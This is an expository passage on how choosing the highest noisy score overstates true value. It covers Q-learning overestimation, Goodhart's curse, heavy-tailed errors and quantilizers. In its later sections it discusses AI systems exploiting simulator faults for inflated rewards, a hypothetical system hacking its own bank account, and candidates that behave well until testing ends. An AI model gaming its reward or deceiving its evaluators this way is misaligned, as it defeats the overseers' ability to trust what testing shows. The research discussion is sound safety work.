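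Measuring the loop's gain without bias is easier than improving the loop. Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 items normally uses, and removed the average bias. The typical error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still too large to detect a gain of a few points.

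### Overestimates that spread in Q-learning

The overestimate affects the winner's score in leaderboards and self-improvement loops. In some forms of reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, the overestimate also spreads to the estimated values of other actions.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the value of each action in each situation. This value, Q, includes the immediate reward and all later rewards if the system goes on to act as well as it can. After taking an action, receiving a reward r and reaching a new situation s′, the system moves its estimate for that action toward

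r + γ·max Q(s′, a′).

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new situation, and γ is a number below one that gives later rewards less weight. Since the Q values are noisy estimates, their maximum tends to be too high. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz showed in 1993 that if m actions are equally good and the errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε, the target is too high by γε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. Without γ, the same formula gives the average amount by which the highest estimate in a common-value auction exceeds the prize's value.

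The inflated target raises the estimate for the previous action, which raises the target for the action before that. If the maximum adds an error of b at every step, the total error E settles where E = γ(E + b), so E = γb/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.95, that is 19 times b. More experience reduces the noise, but the accumulated error can take a very long time to disappear.

In *Double Q-learning* (2010), Hado van Hasselt showed this with roulette. The system could walk away or place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, one version of Q-learning estimated each bet's value at over $22.

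Van Hasselt proposed keeping two sets of estimates, A and B, and training them on separate experiences. To update A, the system finds the action with the highest estimate in A for the new situation, but takes that action's value from B. This is like using half the data to choose an option and the other half to estimate its value. In the roulette experiment, this method came close to the correct values much faster than using a single set of estimates.

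The method can produce estimates that are too low. The target is meant to be the value of the best action, but B gives an unbiased estimate for whichever action A chose, and A sometimes chooses a worse one.

### From Atari games to current practice

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) looked for the same error in DQN, a neural-network system that learned to play Atari video games. DQN's value estimates were too high in all 49 games they tested. In two games where the estimates rose most sharply, its scores dropped as the overestimation began. Overestimation does no harm if it raises every action's estimated value equally, but here it varied between actions and situations, so the system learned to prefer the wrong actions.

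Their version, Double DQN, chose actions with the current network and estimated their values with an older copy. The median score across the games rose from 93.5 to 114.7 percent of a human player's. But the older copy shares many of the current network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. They trained two sets of estimates instead, which reduced the overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47.

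Removing more of the overestimation did not always help. When Nagarajan and colleagues used two separate networks, the estimates often became too low. The overall score was 23 percent better than Double DQN's, but it was 31 percent better when the two sets of estimates shared most of one network. Training the separate networks on separate data too reduced overestimation further but made them play much worse, perhaps because each had less to learn from.

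Designers of current systems for controlling robots and similar machines often accept value estimates that are too low. The widely used soft actor-critic method trains two value networks and takes the lower of their two estimates. If the estimates have independent normal errors with the same standard deviation, the lower one is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the true value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that underestimation may slow learning, while overestimation can lead the system to choose actions that only look good. Another approach discards the highest value estimates before averaging the rest. In tests for *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026), performance dropped substantially without this step.

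Researchers still disagree about how much pessimism is useful. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that some overestimation can help in certain environments. One possible reason is that a system that overrates an action will try it, and the result will correct the estimate. A system that learns only from fixed records can't test its estimates this way, so an error about a rarely tried action may never be discovered. Conservative Q-learning, which *A Tutorial* (2025) describes as one of the best-performing methods for learning from fixed records, deliberately keeps value estimates low during training.

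### Searching a million candidates

None of these studies covers a search through millions of candidates, but the normal model gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose the true accuracy of candidate programs has a standard deviation of 1 point, and a test with about 100 tasks adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. The reliability ratio is then 1/17.

| Candidates | Average lead of the top score | Real part | Illusory part |
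|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.4 | 0.8 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 1.2 | 18.9 |

(All figures are in percentage points above the average candidate, with small differences from rounding.)

Testing a thousand times as many candidates raises the real gain by only 0.4 points. With perfect measurement, the best of a million would be 4.9 points above average, so most of the possible gain is lost to noise. Better measurement would help far more here than more candidates. The developer could retest just the highest-scoring few thousand on new tasks instead of measuring all million better. These figures assume that errors are normal out to almost five standard deviations, which isn't guaranteed in a real test.

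An exact checker removes the error. A proof checker, for example, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, so every proof it accepts is valid, no matter how many the system tried. More attempts can only raise the chance of finding a valid proof. If one attempt in a million is correct, a million independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of including a correct one, which the checker will accept.

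A nearly exact checker is much less useful when correct answers are rare. If one attempt in a million is correct and the checker accepts one wrong attempt in 100,000, it will produce about ten false successes for every real one. Software tests are usually checkers of this kind, because a faulty program can pass them all. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it was given, which may not be the statement the user meant.

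A system's score can also be inaccurate even when each of its answers is marked exactly. Hu and Tang's loops checked each answer against a known correct one, yet their scores were up to 20 points too high, because 16 items are too few to show how well an instruction will do on the rest.

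## Whether selecting on noise only disappoints or can lead to catastrophe

The highest score in a large search is usually too high, but AI safety researchers disagree about how much harm this can do. Some expect only disappointment, while others expect disaster if a very capable AI system searches through enough plans. They differ mainly on whether errors are independent of true value, how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, how much harm an average option would do, and whether the system can detect and correct its own errors.

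### Why the top score might be safe

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant advises people who face only regressional Goodhart to keep choosing the highest score. One argument for this is that if all the errors come from one distribution and are independent of true value, choosing the highest score never does worse, on average, than choosing at random. Of two options with the same error, the better one gets the higher score, so better options are at least as likely to be chosen, however large the errors. In the earlier example of ten actions, choosing the highest score did worse than choosing at random because the bad actions also had noisier estimates.

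Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that choosing by posterior mean removes the disappointment and sometimes improves the choice. In their example, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and every score is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal chances. An option that scores 11 is almost certainly worth 1, since a true value of 21 is practically impossible. An option that scores −8 is worth 2, so it is better despite its lower score. With 30 options, about 15 get scores that are too high. Choosing the highest raw score selects the best of those, worth about 1.7 on average, while choosing by posterior mean selects the best of all 30, worth 2.04 on average.

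Demski and Garrabrant explain why this solution is harder than it looks. The calculation is often infeasible. It is also trustworthy only if the prior gives some probability to the true state of the world, and an AI system that is smaller than the world around it can't store a complete description of that world. They also doubt that a prior could account for the flaws in proposals that a long search has optimized to score well under that same prior.

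### Goodhart's curse

In Arbital, Yudkowsky argues from this weakness that an AI system searching for very high scores will tend to find options whose scores exceed their real value to people, even if the system bears no ill will. A more powerful system searches more widely, so it can find smaller loopholes in the scoring.

One proposed safeguard is to make the system uncertain about its goal, so that it avoids plans whose value it doubts. Yudkowsky replies that the system's estimate of its formal goal can be wrong, and so can the formal goal itself, which is the designers' attempt to describe what people value. Learning more improves the estimate but doesn't correct a mistake in the formal goal.

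Suppose the designers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the system knows little about brains, so it treats a shouted warning not to kill the cat as useful evidence. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that giving people heroin best satisfies the definition. It has now lost the uncertainty that served as a safeguard, so it no longer treats people's protests as evidence. Designers could make the system permanently more cautious, but it might then refuse to do anything. They would be tempted to add exceptions for cases that seemed safe, and a wide search would find the mistakes in those exceptions.

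This is a strong argument that statistical caution can't repair a wrong definition. It doesn't show that every small error in a goal leads to disaster, and the Arbital entry concedes that nobody had convincingly worked out when the curse applies. The entry includes a counterexample from Garrabrant, in which the score and the goal are positively correlated and jointly normal, so the highest score will probably bring a very good result. By contrast, a system that maximizes smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiling faces that contain no happiness, although making people happy would also have produced more smiles than usual.

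### When heavy-tailed errors cancel the gain

Researchers have since worked out much of the answer for independent errors, and it depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose half of the options are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1. At a score of u, the odds that an option is worth 1 are f(u − 1)/f(u), where f is the density of the errors. The table compares normal errors with errors from two other distributions. Under the Laplace distribution, large errors become rarer at an exponential rate. Under a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the chance of an error above x falls more slowly, roughly as 1/x³ for large x.

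| Score | Chance of being worth 1, normal errors | Exponential tails | Heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 60% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 80% | 52% |

With heavy tails, a very high score hardly distinguishes better options from worse ones, because an error of 50 is almost as likely as one of 49. The same happened with the simulated firms whose luck followed a Cauchy distribution. In the heavy-tailed case, about one option in 4,000 scores above 10 and about one in 570,000 scores above 50, so the problem becomes severe only in a very large search.

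Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that the same three patterns hold whenever true values have an upper limit. As the number of options grows, the true value of the chosen option approaches the maximum if the errors are normal, levels off below the maximum if the errors have exponential tails, and returns to the average if the tails are heavier.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give conditions that also cover true values without an upper limit. The average true value of options scoring above t returns to the average for all options, as t grows, if:

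- the errors are independent of true value;
- the errors are "subexponential", which means that when two of them add up to a very large total, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it;
- true values have a finite average, and very high ones are much rarer than equally large errors. (For some p above 1, t^p times the chance of a true value above t must become negligible compared with the chance of an error above t.)

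A score of 10 can come from a true value of 5 with an error of 5, or from a true value of 0 with an error of 10. If true values and errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second, so high scores tend to contain both true value and error. If both densities instead fall off like e^(−√x), the second combination is almost four times as likely as the first. An extreme score then comes almost entirely from one source, and if large errors are much more common than large true values, that source is error.

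Kwa and colleagues also prove an opposite result, in which stronger selection raises the average true value without limit. The result holds if true values have no upper limit and errors above t + 1 become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t as t grows. Normally distributed errors meet the second condition. With a standard deviation of 1, errors above 4 are about 110 times as common as errors above 5, and errors above 9 are about 15,000 times as common as errors above 10.

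El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found similar patterns when they examined how well the score tracks the goal among the top scorers. With a goal between 0 and 1 and power-law errors, the average goal value rose as selection tightened, then dropped sharply back to its starting point. As a rough guide, they suggest that keeping less than about the top half could be counterproductive even when the overall correlation between score and goal is 0.9. But when the goal also followed a power law, with a much thinner tail than the errors, the decline started only at around the top one in 4 million. When the goal had the thicker tail, the score became an excellent guide at the extremes.

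### How bad an average option is

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" narrowly, to mean that the result of selection is no better than an option picked without looking at the scores. The word echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a model losing an old skill while learning a new one.

For a donor choosing among charities of average value zero, this would mean a wasted donation. For a company that relies on selection or training to make an AI model safe, it would mean that the model was no safer than before. That would only waste effort if the model's ordinary behaviour is harmless, but it would be a disaster in the everyday sense if the model is powerful enough that carrying out a random plan would do great damage. The theorems don't determine which case applies, because they set the average true value to zero without specifying how good or bad an outcome of value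 zero is.

Developers often train a model to get higher scores while penalizing its KL divergence from the original model, to stop it changing too much. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, the average score can rise without limit while this penalty shrinks toward zero. If true values are light-tailed, such a small change in the model can't improve them noticeably. Suppose the original model scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers and above 10,000 once in a trillion. A new model that scores above 1,000 in 1 percent of its answers gains about 10 points on average with a KL of only 0.15, less than the KL from picking the better of two answers. One that scores above 10,000 once in 1,000 answers gains about as much with a KL of only 0.02.

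This result doesn't require independence, but it shows only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise both the score and the KL, which might allow true value to rise too. Limiting the range of scores would prevent the problem but could create another, since a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

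### When the errors depend on true value

All the reassuring results for light-tailed errors assume that the errors are independent of the true values. Kwa and colleagues show how much this assumption matters with an example in which true values are standard normal. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and every other option's score equals its true value. The errors average zero at every true value, and none is heavy-tailed.

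They state that the average true value returns to 0 under strong selection, but with these numbers it approaches 1. The highest scores come almost entirely from the noisy group, and within that group the options worth nearly 1 need the least luck to score that high. Strong selection therefore limits the gain without eliminating it. With a small change to the example, so that the noisy options are those worth between −1 and 0, the average approaches 0 and the gain disappears. If the noisy options are those worth between −2 and −1, the average approaches −1, which is worse than a random pick.

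Even in the original version, measuring the best options perfectly makes the choice worse, because they can no longer have the lucky errors they would need to outscore mediocre ones. Options that score above 5 are worth about 0.36 on average. If every option were measured with the same amount of noise, they would be worth 1.16, and that average would keep rising with the score.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normal errors that average zero. If true values are bounded and the errors vary most at one true value, strong enough selection picks options with that value, however bad it is. In one of their simulations, worse options had noisier scores. With only 512 options, the average true value of the selected option fell 1.94 standard deviations from its peak and ended below that of a random pick. In another case where selection failed, the score still ranked 83 percent of pairs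 correctly. The same logic applies to the right and wrong answers that Yano and colleagues studied, where wrong answers are eventually selected if their scores vary more.

Selection can lead to catastrophe even when the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed such a case, in which the errors have thicker tails for worse options. As selection gets stronger, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit.

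Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two kinds of dependence. In the first, true values and errors are jointly normal. If a is the variance of true values, b the variance of errors and c their covariance, the average true value of options scoring above a high cut-off m is approximately

m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If true values vary more than errors, this always rises with m, so dependence alone does no harm. It can turn negative if the errors vary more and tend to be low when true values are high. The score would then mislead even among ordinary options, so a modest test could reveal the problem.

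In the second kind, true values average 1 and can't go below 0, and the worst options tend to have the largest errors. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², options scoring above 20 are worth only about 0.0025 on average. Selecting for high scores therefore pushes the true value toward its minimum of 0 instead of its average. This happens faster when the errors have lighter tails, because a very large error is then even stronger evidence of a bad option.

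### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and also used Starling to score 16,000 answers from a language model. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the answers looked approximately normal. One outlier made Starling's scores on random text ambiguous.

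Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched deliberately for text that Starling would score highly. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the language model's own answers, but the model was extremely unlikely to write it. Raising its probability to 1 percent would require a KL divergence of 13.35, as much as picking the best of about 1.7 million answers, and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search found no sign of the rare, enormous scores that the training result requires, though a stronger search might.

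Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they are little evidence of whether the errors are independent of the true reward. The OASST reward model that lowered accuracy in the best-of-n experiments came from the same project as the OpenAssistant model and was the same size. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence explains the fall in true reward that Gao's team found, though they also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

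Gui and colleagues measured how reward model scores relate to correctness. They tested 13 reward models on five sets of questions, with 32 answers to each question from each of four language models. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and question set, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct at least as often as answers in general. All six exceptions were on one set of programming problems. On those problems, picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers instead of a random one lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points with the reward model Starling-7B and by 7.6 points with the much larger Nemotron-340B.

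The Starling model may be the one that Kwa and colleagues had tested. If so, a reward model with apparently light-tailed scores did much worse than chance at picking programs. Gui and colleagues tested how well several measures predicted where limiting the number of answers would help, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The spread of the top scores was a poor predictor, at 0.36. The correctness of the top-scoring answers got 0.98, and the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs got 0.97.

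These results cover at most 32 answers per question, so failures could still appear in larger searches. In the same researchers' simulations, some heavy-tailed errors caused no decline even with 512 options, because their tails differed noticeably from those of a normal distribution only at more extreme values.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes a method that uses only the scores and chooses more cautiously when it detects a heavy tail. But the method first rescales all scores to between 0 and 1, and "heavy tail" there means that many answers score close to the maximum. Its reported improvements therefore don't test the theorems about rare, enormous errors.

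Current measurements may also be a poor guide to future systems. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that AI systems have exploited faults in physics simulators to produce values thousands of times larger than normal. It also gives the hypothetical example of a system that is rewarded for wealth and has a tiny chance of hacking its own bank account. One reader replied that such enormous rewards would be easy to spot during training. That seems right when people can inspect the rewards, but less so when a system evaluates plans internally.

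### Errors that are not noise

Critics of these models object that errors in an AI system's goals rarely resemble independent noise. An expert who judges ordinary research proposals well may still approve a terrible one written to manipulate them. The proposal's content would cause that error, and the usual relation between approval and quality would no longer hold. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice.

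Garrabrant gives a geometric example of extremal Goodhart. Score and goal are positively correlated and jointly normal, except that only points within a large circle around the average are possible. Moderate selection on the score improves the goal. But the highest possible score lies on the edge of the circle, where the goal is at its average. A search long enough to reach that point loses everything it had gained, even though the example has no added noise and no heavy tails.

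Adversarial Goodhart is harder to detect. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large enough search will include candidates with aims of their own, and that a capable candidate of this kind would behave well until testing ended. Held-out data removes the optimizer's curse because a lucky error doesn't carry over to a new test, but a candidate that recognizes tests can pass any number of them. They think the four kinds of Goodhart effect tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger, from regressional to adversarial. Correcting for noise may therefore solve only the first of these problems.

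*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* goes further and denies that the regressional kind is Goodhart's law at all. The law concerns a measure that stops working once people aim for it, whereas height, for example, may predict basketball skill just as well among tall people as among others. The correlation between score and goal does weaken among top scorers, but that can be misleading. If the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, the correlation within the top 1 percent of scores is only 0.54 because those scores are close together. An extra point of score still predicts the same improvement in the goal.

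The objection holds for normally distributed noise but not for noise in general. With heavy-tailed errors, a higher score can predict a lower true value even if the errors are independent, so the measure stops working at the highest scores. This fits the usual statement of Goodhart's law, even though circumstances haven't changed and there is no adversary.

### Systems that don't search for the highest score

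Alex Turner, who devised the raffle with the book and the widgets, questions whether a sensible agent would search this way. Turner cares about a brother, though surely imperfectly. If any imperfection in a goal led to disaster under strong optimization, a much more intelligent Turner would end up doing things the brother would hate. Turner finds this implausible, because someone who knows that it is foolish to rate a trillion plans and carry out the top one can avoid doing so.

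In the essay, an imagined Yudkowsky answers that people don't search hard enough to run into the worst forms of the curse. Turner responds that terms like "powerful search" need a clear meaning before they can support a prediction. Turner later called the essay's presentation somewhat confused, but its central point holds. The curse applies to a way of making decisions that intelligence doesn't obviously require.

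The example leaves out Yudkowsky's harder case, a system whose formal goal is wrong. Turner wants the brother to be happy by the brother's own standards, so foreseeing that a plan would make him miserable is a reason to reject it. A system with the wrong goal has no such reason. It could correct every error in its estimate of that goal and still carry out a plan that people would hate. Self-correction therefore helps with noisy estimates, but it helps with a mistaken goal only if the system also aims to have the right goal.

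Developers train models to get high scores and keep the versions that do best, as in the self-improvement loops. A system that never maximizes anything can therefore still be the product of a search that selected for errors.

*Embedded Agency* describes a more exact way to limit optimization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. A *quantilizer* draws options from a distribution that people already trust and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f. If scores in that distribution are off by at most c on average, the pick's expected overestimate is at most c/f, because in the worst case all the error lies within the top fraction. With an average error of 1 and a choice from the top 1 percent, the expected overestimate is at most 100. This bound holds for heavy-tailed errors and for errors that depend on true value.

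Quantilization requires a distribution that is safe to draw from, which again raises the question of how bad an average option is. Someone also has to choose the fraction f, and lowering it may appear to improve the results until they suddenly get much worse. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep using quantilization when it improves itself or builds a successor.
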